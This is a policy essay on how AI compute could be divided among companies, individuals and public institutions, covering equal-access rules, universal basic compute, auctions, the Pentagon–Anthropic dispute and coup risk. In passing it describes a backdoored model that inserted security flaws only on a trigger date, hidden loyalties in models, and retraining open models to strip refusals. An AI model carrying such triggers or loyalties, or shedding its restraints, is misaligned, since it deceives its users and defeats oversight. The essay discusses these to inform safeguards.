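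A stronger objection is that equal treatment may discourage investment in shared capacity. At $35,000 per chip, the owner's hardware cost $3.5 billion, yet its laboratory gets only 40,000 chips in the shortage. To be sure of 60,000 under equal treatment, the owner would have to meet everyone's demand by buying another 50,000 chips for $1.75 billion. It could instead have built a private cluster of 60,000 chips for $2.1 billion and rented none of them out. An owner that cares most about its own model may prefer the private cluster, and then the rival and the small customers would get no chips from it.

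Some companies would be more tempted to leave the cloud business than others. Amazon earned about 60% of its operating income from its cloud when Ramzanali wrote, so it would be very reluctant to leave. Google, which has a leading laboratory and a smaller cloud, would be more tempted. A legislature could remove the temptation by extending the duty to every cluster above a certain size, but Meta and others would then have to open data centres that they built only for themselves.

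### Who still holds the switch

These rules address exclusion and overcharging much better than they address the seizure of power. A chief executive who secretly diverts 1% of a company's chips harms no customer and overcharges nobody. An equal-treatment case might expose the diversion if a customer noticed missing capacity, but investigators would be looking for unfair prices.

A stricter separation law that forbade frontier developers to own large clusters could help more. Every developer would then have to rent, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do now, and anyone plotting inside a lab would depend on chips that another company could turn off. Ramzanali's bill doesn't go that far. A duty to serve everyone equally could even make a cloud company a weaker check, since it would need good evidence of unlawful use before cutting off a customer it suspected.

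None of the rules gives the public any chips. A hospital with no budget for computing gains nothing from an equal right to buy it, and in a shortage even a hospital with money could lose an auction to a frontier developer. But for a government with money, a duty to serve would remove one of the main reasons to own chips, the risk that companies might refuse to sell. The government could rent 17% of the country's capacity and sue any owner that refused. Renting would be adequate for most research and public services, but a poor arrangement for the police or the armed forces, because the owner could still switch off the machines in a conflict.

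## Giving capacity to individuals instead of governments

Public supercomputers, set-asides and access rules all let governments influence who uses compute. Some people in the AI industry would rather spread its use so widely among individuals that neither officials nor companies could dominate them. Boaz Barak argued for something like this in July 2026, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay on the idea in August. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has suggested a more literal version, giving everyone on Earth an equal share of compute.

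### From mainframes to personal computers

Barak's *All Watched Over* compares today's AI with the computers of the 1960s. These were huge, expensive machines from companies such as IBM, and many people on the left hated them as part of the military-industrial complex. A group of Californian hackers shared those politics but loved the technology, and thought small, cheap computers could free people from large institutions. Their movement led to the Apple II and the personal computer.

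Barak wants AI to take a similar path and worries that fear will prevent it. People who think AI is very dangerous often want to leave it to the government, a careful laboratory or a well-behaved AI. Barak, who works on AI safety, accepts that the dangers are real. But Soviet spies were also real in the McCarthy era, as were terrorists when Edward Snowden exposed the National Security Agency's surveillance, and Barak thinks Americans gave up too much freedom both times. The United States has relied on checks and balances, which work even when presidents are not saints. Barak wants developers to build a similar division of power into AI from the start.

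Barak admits that AI is moving in the opposite direction from computers, which spread because they shrank, since developers improve AI by using more chips in bigger data centres. Barak thinks people, institutions and legislators can still choose a different outcome, but doesn't say how they should divide the chips. Barak's argument is against monopoly, so it also allows some public ownership. A government could hold 17% of a country's compute without violating Barak's principle if several others held the rest.

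### Zuckerberg's balance of power

In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, dated 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg argues that safety depends on a balance of power. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, he thinks courts would be fairer than they are now. He reasons the same way about hacking. If only one person had a superhuman hacker, they could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use them to repair their own systems.

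He rejects the idea of a single benevolent superintelligence, because people's values conflict and any one system would have to favour some over others. Police and armed forces would still have more compute than criminals. Developers would also lend engineers and early versions of new models to the government so that it could fix weaknesses in critical systems.

Meta plans to offer free versions to billions of people and to sell extra compute through a "dynamic auction mechanism". Zuckerberg also wants Meta, other developers and cloud companies to commit the "significant majority" of compute to people's own goals, while some of the rest goes to AI that improves itself. The marketing news site PPC Land points out that he does not define this majority or explain how anyone would verify it. Goodman objects that the companies would still decide how to divide the compute, so the public would have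 to trust them.

Zuckerberg himself raises a more serious problem, which is that a self-improving AI might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt. An AI with 1% of the world's compute would then have slightly more effective compute than everyone else combined (1 × 100 against 99), so even a 99% share for ordinary people would be too small to outweigh it. He suggests that several developers might reach this stage at about the same time and check each other. Individuals would then depend on a balance among companies in which they had no part. The hundredfold gain is hypothetical, though, and rivals would probably copy some of the improvements.

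In Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, complains that Zuckerberg treats safety as a question of who has AI, even though developers can't yet reliably control it. Newton also asks how the plan would handle irreversible harm, such as an engineered pandemic. Two good lawyers may offset each other, but giving a million people good AI wouldn't let them recall a virus. Zuckerberg does propose limits on the production of harmful materials and faster approval of treatments, but both are jobs for a government, however widely people share AI.

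He also expects billions of users to act as a check on AI, because people won't adopt an agent that works against them. Daily use would expose an agent that often misbehaves, but probably not one that misbehaves only after a rare signal. For example, an experimental Anthropic model inserted security flaws into code only when told the year was 2024.

### An equal slice for everyone

Altman's proposal grew out of an interest in basic income. He had organised a trial that gave more than 3,000 people between $50 and $1,000 a month. In 2024, as TechSpot reported, he wondered on a podcast whether the future might look more like "universal basic compute", in which everybody would get a share of a future model's computing power to use, resell or donate to cancer research. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People* includes a longer passage, in which he said just before this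 that money would not solve all of people's problems.

Sam Altman's essay *Three Observations* (2025) mentions a "compute budget" for everyone on Earth, but also suggests that making AI much cheaper might be enough. According to eWeek's *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild*, later that year he described dividing part of the world's AI capacity equally among its people, who could use, sell or pool their shares. He preferred this to a monthly cheque because people would own part of something that grows. Rude Vulture's *Sam Altman explains how people will generate wealth if AI does everything* quotes him as saying, "Everybody gets one trillion tokens".

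Giving a trillion tokens to each of 8 billion people would require 8 × 10²¹ tokens. The world processes about 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, according to an estimate cited in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). At that rate, the full allotment would take 50,000 years.

A tenth of existing capacity is a more practical amount. Manufacturers had sold 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Ten per cent of that, divided among 8 billion people, is one chip for every 4,000 people, or 22 seconds of chip time per person per day. At $3 per chip-hour, each person's share would be worth $6.60 a year.

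How much someone can do with 22 seconds depends on how much text the model has to read. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens Nvidia's Blackwell chips, then about 40% of the world's capacity, could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. A tenth of world capacity could produce about a quarter as many, assuming other chips run the model equally well. Each answer in the table is 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words.

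| Type of request | Tokens the model reads each time | Requests per person per day |
|---|---|---|
| General use | 8,000 | 54 |
| A step in an AI agent's programming work | 25,000 | 16 |
| A step in a much longer session | 128,000 | 1 or 2 |

The allotment would be plenty for somebody who asks a few questions a day, but not for somebody whose job depends on AI agents. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, Meta's employees each use about a million output tokens a day, some 60 times the allotment for programming work. OpenAI's heaviest internal user uses 100 billion tokens a month, according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026). If that includes the text the model reads, it equals the allotments of nearly 8,000 people. All 8 billion allotments together would be only slightly more compute than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

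The slices would grow, however. Liang's (2026) figures for July 2026 in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* imply a world total of about 44 million H100-equivalents, which would raise each person's daily time to 48 seconds. Chip counts also understate the improvement, because Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for agents' work grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Another year of 4.6-fold growth would turn 16 programming requests a day into about 75.

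A worldwide division would be hard to negotiate. About 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If Congress divided a tenth of American compute among Americans only, each would get about 17 times as much as under the worldwide plan, so American voters would have a strong reason to prefer the national plan.

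Altman hasn't explained who would make companies give up a tenth of their capacity. A government would have to force them unless they volunteered, and some agency would have to keep the list of recipients and stop people from claiming twice. Universal basic compute would therefore be a set-aside for everyone that required considerable government involvement.

### What resale would do

Under Altman's plan people could sell their slices, and many probably would. A year's use of all 8 billion slices would cost about $53 billion at $3 an hour, which Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta together now spend in about three weeks. If nine people in ten sold, individuals would keep 1% of the world's compute and the highest bidders would get the other 9%. The sellers would gain a little money, but control of the chips would be almost as concentrated as before.

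Russia had a similar experience in 1992, when it gave its citizens tradable vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and managers and investment funds collected them.

A ban on sales would avoid this but waste the computing time people didn't use. A milder rule could let people sell one month's use at a time, but not the right itself. Buyers would have to keep paying, and people who changed their minds could take their slices back the next month.

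Pooling would spread power more effectively. A hundred million people who combined their slices would have 25,000 H100s, enough to do 10²⁶ operations in about four months at 40% of peak speed. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train, according to Kaplan, the company's chief science officer. The members would need to have their computing time on the same large cluster and hire people who could train a model, and whoever ran the pool would also become powerful.

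### Who wins an auction

Zuckerberg says his auction will guarantee the lowest possible price and direct capacity to whatever people collectively find most valuable. He doesn't specify the auction's rules, but a common type of auction shows the difficulty.

Suppose Meta has 100 hours of agent time to sell. An investment firm wants 60 hours and would pay up to $50 an hour, a shop wants 30 at up to $10, and a student wants 20 at up to $2. The highest bids win, and every winner pays the highest losing bid. The firm and the shop get all the hours they want, the student gets the remaining 10, and the price is $2 an hour. Then the firm raises its request to 90 hours. It gets all 90, the shop gets 10, the student gets none, and the price rises to $10 an hour.

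The auction has done what Zuckerberg promised if "valuable" means what people will pay. But the student may need the time as much as the firm does and have less money. In *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue*, the journalist O'Malley (2026) describes a mild form of this problem. His $20-a-month ChatGPT plan sometimes blocks him for hours or days, and he can't comfortably afford the $100 plan, which allows five times as much use. He fears that poorer people will fall much further behind if AI becomes as necessary as a smartphone.

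Altman made much the same point in Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*. If compute is scarce, he said, either its price gets very high and it "kind of goes to rich people", or society decides centrally how to use it, which he thinks almost always goes badly. He would rather "flood the market". Doing so will take a while if Epoch AI is right that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to produce them is growing 3.4-fold.

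Meta's free service would help people who lose the auction, but Zuckerberg doesn't say how much each person would get. If paid demand rose, each free hour would cost Meta more in lost sales, so the company would be tempted to offer less. Giving everyone an equal allotment of personal credits to bid with instead of dollars could protect people better, but only if the rich couldn't buy up the credits.

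### Open models and other people's data centres

A company can close an account or change what its AI will do, so a personal agent on its servers is never fully personal. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Future* objects that "access is not power." Zuckerberg promises a private mode in which Meta can't see people's information, but that wouldn't stop Meta from ending the service.

Open-weight models remove part of this dependence, because nobody can recall a copy that people have already downloaded. Axios' *Zuckerberg* reported that Meta was resuming such releases with Muse Glimmer. Small models can run at home. The programmer Willison (2025), who has kept a public log of AI developments, was running a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters on a laptop by November 2026. At half a byte per parameter, its weights take up about 14 gigabytes. The weights of Kimi K2.6 take up 500 gigabytes,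 far more than an ordinary laptop can hold in memory.

Most people who want to use a large open model need someone else's data centre. The hyperscalers own most of the machines, so the freedom to copy a model does little to spread control of those machines. Goodman cites a 2024 US government report that called access to compute a significant obstacle to innovation with open models. Her proposals include public credits and common carriage.

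Defenders of the individual approach can reply that competition limits what any data-centre owner can do. If one cloud refuses to run an open model or charges too much, customers can run the same model on another. Kimi K2.6 cost $4 per million output tokens in May 2026, while GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much. Epoch AI guesses that Kimi is much smaller, which would explain part of the difference, but it also thinks Kimi's developer charges little more than its costs. Moving a personal agent would be harder than moving a model, because the old company might hold years of information about the agent's owner.

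Prices are also falling fast for everyone. Altman, quoted by Willison, has put the decline at about tenfold a year for a given level of ability. His example of a 150-fold drop between GPT-4 and GPT-4o looks far too large, since Epoch AI puts that drop at fourfold to sixfold at GPT-4o's launch. The general trend has better support, as Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports research showing that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. Epoch AI expects a shortage to push everyday users towards smaller, cheaper models that soon match the previous leaders.

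Giving capacity to individuals is a good answer to the fear that poor people will have no useful AI. It does less to prevent concentrated power, which depends on how much AI some people have compared with others. If prices fall tenfold, a company that could buy a million times as much AI as a household still can. A model that runs on a laptop is the hardest kind for anyone to withdraw, but it is months or more behind the best models and won't protect its owner from an opponent with a data centre.

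Groups of people could do better than individuals. Epoch AI estimates that a rack of 72 Blackwell chips running Kimi K2.6 can produce about 400,000 tokens a second when requests are short, enough to serve some 11,000 people at once at 35 tokens a second each. With the longest requests in Epoch's table, it could serve fewer than 300. Even at $35,000 per chip, the price of Colossus's older hardware, the rack would cost $2.5 million. A town, a union or a large co-operative could afford that, and no AI company could switch it off. The members would need rules about who could use it and a way to remove the people in charge.

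## When public compute concentrates power in the state

The case against a large public share of compute is that governments already hold much of the power needed to take over a country. A company attempting a takeover would have to overcome the police, the army and the law. A head of government commands the police and the army and has considerable influence over the law, so only officials, courts, legislators and voters stand in the way. Extra compute could help a leader overcome all four. On this view, private chips protect people partly because the government doesn't control them, and a public share of 36%, the higher version of the spending benchmark, might remove the last checks on whoever is in charge.

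### What an elected leader could do

A leader who replaced officials with obedient AI would no longer have to fear refusals or leaks. Davidson and colleagues are especially worried about this in institutions meant to restrain the leader, such as electoral commissions.

Replacing the civil service with AI would take a small part of the country's chips. The US federal government has about 2 million civilian employees. On Epoch AI's middle estimate for 2025, one H100-equivalent could do the work of about 15 people, so matching that workforce would take about 130,000 chips. That is about 1% of American compute, if the United States has 72% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. At the low end of Epoch's range, it would take 2.4 million chips, or 17%. The AI of 2025 could do only part of this work. But if later systems can do the rest, cutting the public share from 36% to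 17% would still leave a leader with enough compute to replace the civil service.

Surveillance needs even less compute. Suppose an AI reads 10,000 tokens a day (roughly 7,500 words) of messages, purchases and travel records about each of 340 million Americans, or 3.4 trillion tokens in total. OpenAI's chips could produce about 19 trillion tokens a day on the same 2025 estimate, so the job would take about 86,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.6% of American compute. The true figure is probably lower, because reading a token takes less compute than writing one.

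Under American law, the government can already buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, according to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues that AI could assemble these scattered records into a picture of any person's life.

A leader could then enforce the law selectively. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) gives the example of drivers who roll through a stop sign at an empty crossing. Police ignore most of them, but in 2022 the American road-safety regulator made Tesla recall self-driving software that did the same. If cameras and AI caught every human driver too, nearly everyone would have a record of offences, and a government could prosecute only its opponents.

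Courts might struggle to keep up with a government that uses AI to draft orders. If AI let an administration draft 500 legally complex orders a week, and each took a judge a week to review, the reviews would occupy most of the country's federal trial judges. Judges could still suspend orders before studying them fully, but they would be deciding in a hurry, against a government whose AI had already looked for weak points in the law. Davidson and colleagues expect a leader with exclusive access to advanced AI to use it similarly against political opponents, by planning campaigns, forming alliances and spreading targeted disinformation.

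### Between an overbearing state and an absent one

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society are both strong. The corridor lies between what they call the absent Leviathan, a state too weak to keep order or protect rights, and the despotic Leviathan, a state that suppresses its own people. Both the state and groups in society keep trying to gain power, so a country stays in the corridor only if both grow stronger together.

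Bullock and colleagues apply this account to artificial general intelligence and think AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. New technology has moved countries within the corridor before. Factories brought workers together and made mass protest harder to suppress, and democracies responded with social security and formal collective bargaining.

A state could become despotic by automating its civil service. In some agencies a central computer system already makes routine decisions and few officials deal with the public. AI that could exercise judgement would let this arrangement spread to complicated cases. Bullock and colleagues expect a very small number of people to end up deciding everything unless somebody deliberately builds in ways for others to influence the system. The opposite danger is that private groups adopt AI faster than the government does and the state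 loses the ability to govern. These groups could hide their money in structures that no tax inspector can follow, manipulate elections or organise an insurgency.

The paper doesn't discuss shares of compute, but its argument applies to them. If the public share is too small, regulators can't check what companies' AI is doing, and people start to depend on those companies for things the state used to provide. If it is too large, the government no longer needs the cooperation that gives society its influence. How fast the public share grows also matters. If the total stock of chips triples every year, a government that buys 36% of new chips can hold almost 36% of the stock within three years. If courts, newspapers and local councils are still working without AI by then, the state will have gained power relative to the rest of society.

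A rough calculation suggests why the right public share differs between countries. Suppose the state's police and legal powers make each public chip worth *m* private ones in a contest with the rest of society. The two sides are equal when the public share is 1/(1 + *m*), which is half if *m* is 1, a quarter if *m* is 3 and a tenth if *m* is 9. Nobody can measure *m*, but it is larger where judges are weak and the police obey one person, so the public share should be smaller there, however much the government spends.

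This calculation is too generous to companies because it treats everyone outside the government as one side, when five companies holding 64% of the compute is not the same as society as a whole holding it. The corridor is a way of thinking about the balance and has no measured width, and Bullock and colleagues offer no data on how close any country is to its edges.

### China

In China, the state directs a national computing network. In February 2022 its planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, and three other government bodies approved eight computing hubs and ten clusters of data centres. The programme, called "East Data, West Computing", moves computing work from crowded coastal cities to inland provinces with cheaper electricity. Under a government plan of December 2023, the hub regions were to receive at least 60% of the country's new computing capacity by the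 end of 2025.

State-owned telecoms companies run many of the network's sites, but private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent have large clouds of their own. The state has power over these private companies without owning their computers, because they have little freedom to refuse it. A 2017 law requires every organisation to assist the intelligence services, and the courts answer to the Communist Party. In November 2020 regulators stopped the record share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, less than two weeks after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech.

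Davidson and colleagues note that the Chinese state has also gone further than most in using technology to watch people. By 2017, years before ChatGPT, police in Xinjiang were combining data from cameras, checkpoints and phones to pick out people for detention. Even at the end of 2025, all Chinese customers together had only about 5% of the world's AI compute.

China is good evidence that a government without independent courts will use computing against its own people, and that it can do a great deal of harm with modest hardware. But the Party had removed most checks on its power long before it built the hubs, so China is poor evidence that public compute removes them. It also suggests that a large private share of compute offers little protection when owners cannot refuse the government.

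### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American companies can refuse the government's terms, and in 2026 Anthropic did. On 9 January the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, issued a strategy for military AI. Defense One (2026) reported that the strategy required officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. Anthropic would not accept that wording for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

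According to DW, the Pentagon's spokesman said the military had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Amodei replied that some mass surveillance is legal because the law hasn't caught up with AI, so a promise to obey the law would not rule it out. Neither side pointed to a planned operation that the restrictions would have blocked, so the dispute was about who decides what a government may do with AI.

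The government did much more than cancel a contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the president and the defence secretary ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that Anthropic told another court it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Anthropic also pointed out that the department was still requiring it to supply Claude for up to six months.

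The department used two statutes to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, so the company had to sue in two courts, which disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin granted the company a preliminary injunction in March, Lawfare's Roger Parloff noted. In August she called the government's record "slim" and ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against a critic. She wrote that national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", as quoted by the Daily Journal. Her ruling left the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means, MeriTalk reported.

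On 25 September the appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the other statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform national-security work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not count "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a reason to blacklist a contractor (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

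Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will, based on its record since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Until then, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

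A government can thus punish a supplier quickly and severely. A court may block some of the punishment within weeks, but a final decision can take months and may let part of it stand. Even so, the Pentagon didn't get an unrestricted Claude despite its pressure on Anthropic. Anthropic's refusal also made the disagreement public, so judges, journalists and members of Congress could examine it. An official who objected inside a government data centre would have had less money and fewer lawyers than Anthropic, and their boss could have dismissed them.

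One company's refusal can't stop a determined government for long. The Pentagon can buy from a more willing company or download an open-weight model. With enough chips of its own, it could run that model, or retrain it to stop refusing, without anyone's permission. This is the best evidence for the objection to public compute, because chips owned by the executive would remove a check that partly worked in 2026.

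### Dividing compute within government

The public share of compute could extend beyond the executive. Rose Hadshar, a co-author of the coup report, argued in a December 2025 interview with Qureshi that legislatures, courts and investigative journalists should have frontier AI too. She said that society's checks developed over centuries to work at human speed, and may fail when one side has a vast and fast AI workforce. Elections might continue while a small group made all the important decisions. Hadshar therefore favours tools that help many people understand what is happening, along with wider access to compute.

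Separate holdings would give each institution its own chips and its own reasons to guard them.

| Holder | What it could use compute for | How a leader might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive | Public services, tax collection, defence | Already under the leader's control |
| Legislature | Checking budgets and AI-drafted rules | A loyal majority |
| Courts | Reviewing evidence and large numbers of orders | Appointing friendly judges |
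| Public auditor | Testing models and checking usage records | Dismissing the auditor |
| States | Their own services and legal challenges | Withholding federal money |
| Universities | Research and independent tests | Cutting grants |

Public computing is harder to provide to journalists, because a newspaper that relies on a ministry for computing has a reason to soften its coverage of that ministry. A university or an independent trust could distribute the capacity without asking what reporters are working on.

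Dividing computing power among institutions offers little protection unless the division is physical. If all six institutions rent space in one building run by a ministry, the ministry can disconnect five of them in an afternoon. They need separate sites, electricity contracts and administrators. Even then, the executive could use the police to seize a court's data centre, as it could seize the court itself. But a seizure would be public, while a change to a shared allocation table might go unnoticed for months.

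Usage logs make unannounced changes easier to find. Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to record who uses their systems, for what and with how much compute. The public would see an edited version, and trusted outsiders, including legislators from every major party, would see more. A public data centre could follow the same rule. If one month's log accounts for only 95% of the chip-hours estimated from the electricity meter, an auditor knows to look for the other 5%. Auditors could also regularly check each model against a stored digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anybody alters the weights. These checks don't help if the leader appoints the auditor and can read the inspection schedule.

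A supermajority rule would protect the shares themselves. For example, the law could require five of the six holders to agree before any of them transferred chips to another. A leader who controlled the executive and the legislature would still need the consent of three of the other four. But any two holders could also block a sensible transfer, such as lending all the chips to hospitals in an epidemic, so the law might allow loans that expire after a few weeks. The coup report recommends a related protection for a single national AI project, in which the legislature would approve senior appointments and dismissals and perhaps the most dangerous decisions.

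For critical systems, Davidson and colleagues recommend buying AI from several independent suppliers, so that one company's hidden loyalty can't spread through a whole army. They also recommend structuring military command so that no one person can direct enough AI forces to stage a coup. But separate suppliers may not be independent. If three contractors all build on the same developer's model, a flaw or secret loyalty in that model affects all three.

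AI that refuses unlawful orders would restore some of what a government loses when it replaces officials with AI. A model trained this way might decline to fabricate evidence against an opposition candidate, and could alert somebody outside the chain of command. It would be compatible with the Pentagon's "any lawful use" wording, at least on paper. But the law is often unclear, and both sides in a constitutional crisis usually claim to be following it. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that some steps towards a coup are legal, so they want separate rules against acts such as inserting a hidden loyalty. A leader with a loyal majority could also change the law before giving the order.

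Davidson and colleagues hoped that developers could use contracts to restrain governments, because a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms on its own. In its September ruling, however, the Washington court accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable for military operations. If that reasoning stands, a developer whose model refuses too much may lose the government as a customer. Legislation that binds every supplier would be a more durable restraint.

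The report concedes that a powerful leader might remove many of these safeguards. But it suggests that many people might try to seize power only if they had an easy chance, so safeguards that took away such chances might prevent most attempts. Removing a safeguard also takes time and warns everyone else.

### One holder or six

Suppose a country has 100 units of compute, with 36 in public hands and 12.8 held by each of five companies. An executive that controlled the whole public share would have more compute than any one company. If the public share were instead split equally among the six institutions in the table, the executive would have 6 units, less than half as much as any one company, and the other five public bodies would have 30 units between them.

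Now suppose that each holder has a 10% chance of falling under the control of people who want to misuse its compute. To be pessimistic, assume that any captured holders work together, and that a serious attempt to seize power needs 18 units, half the public share. If a single executive controls the whole public share, the chance that the plotters get enough compute is 10%. If six independent holders divide it, the plotters need at least three of them, and the chance falls to 1.6%.

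Real institutions are not independent. A party that wins the presidency often wins the legislature too, and then appoints judges and decides on grants. Suppose half of each holder's risk comes from one shared cause, such as a landslide election that lets one party capture all six at once.

| | One executive | Six independent holders | Six holders with a shared risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that plotters get at least 18 units | 10% | 1.6% | 5.2% |
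| Chance that at least one holder is captured | 10% | 47% | 31% |
| Average amount captured | 3.6 units | 3.6 units | 3.6 units |

The percentages are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. Dividing the public share helps a lot if the holders choose their leaders in different ways, but far less if one election can replace all those leaders. Judges with long terms, states that vote at different times and universities with their own income would therefore be better holders than six federal agencies.

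Dividing the public share puts the public side at a disadvantage against companies, because each public body is then much smaller than any company. Five bodies could pool 30 units in an emergency, more than two companies have together, but they would first have to agree, which a company acting alone would not need to do.

### More holders, more chances of misuse

The bottom row of the table points to an AI safety objection to splitting the public share. Splitting it leaves the average amount of compute in the wrong hands at 3.6 units but raises the chance that somebody misuses some of it. That is a good trade if the danger is a coup, which needs a lot of compute, but not if it is a cyberattack or a biological weapon, for which a small holding may be enough. Each extra holder also needs guards, security staff and careful administrators, and keeping a model's weights in six places gives thieves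 more opportunities to steal them.

With the same shared risk as before, the benefits of adding holders run out quickly.

| Number of equal public holders | Chance that plotters get half the public share | Chance that at least one holder is captured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 19% |
| 6 | 5.2% | 31% |
| 12 | 5.0% | 50% |

Going from one holder to three removes most of the danger that division can remove, while going from six to twelve removes almost none and adds many more chances for small-scale misuse. On these numbers, a handful of public holders is better than one or dozens, though a country with more independent institutions would gain more from adding holders beyond the first few.

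Davidson and colleagues reply to the safety objection by separating AI abilities that are safe to share from those that are not. They think the public should generally have AI that gives strategic advice. Hacking tools should go first to defenders of critical systems, with several parties monitoring their use. Employees and outside auditors should have AI that can do AI research, so that nobody can build AI with a hidden loyalty that others cannot detect. Military AI should stay within a few government bodies that oversee one another. They strongly advise against giving any one actor exclusive access to a dangerous ability. If nobody is supposed to have an ability, they add, the barriers must be impossible to bypass, or one person could end up with it alone.

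A university can therefore hold 6 units of public compute without holding a model that designs pathogens. It could run ordinary open models on its own chips and use more dangerous ones only through a monitored service. The reply is weaker for the chips themselves, because a holder with enough chips and skill could retrain an open model to remove its restraints.

The coup report accepts another of the critics' arguments against dispersal, that a single project could spend more on safety, guard its weights better and avoid racing against rivals. But outsiders would find its misconduct much harder to detect, because nobody else would have comparable AI to check it with. Hadshar is sceptical of a project modelled on the wartime Manhattan Project for similar reasons. She and the philosopher Will MacAskill prefer an arrangement like Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, in which a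 joint body would set the rules and contract with several competing developers. A country could copy this on a smaller scale by keeping its most dangerous models at two or three well-guarded sites under different authorities and spreading the chips for everyday work more widely.
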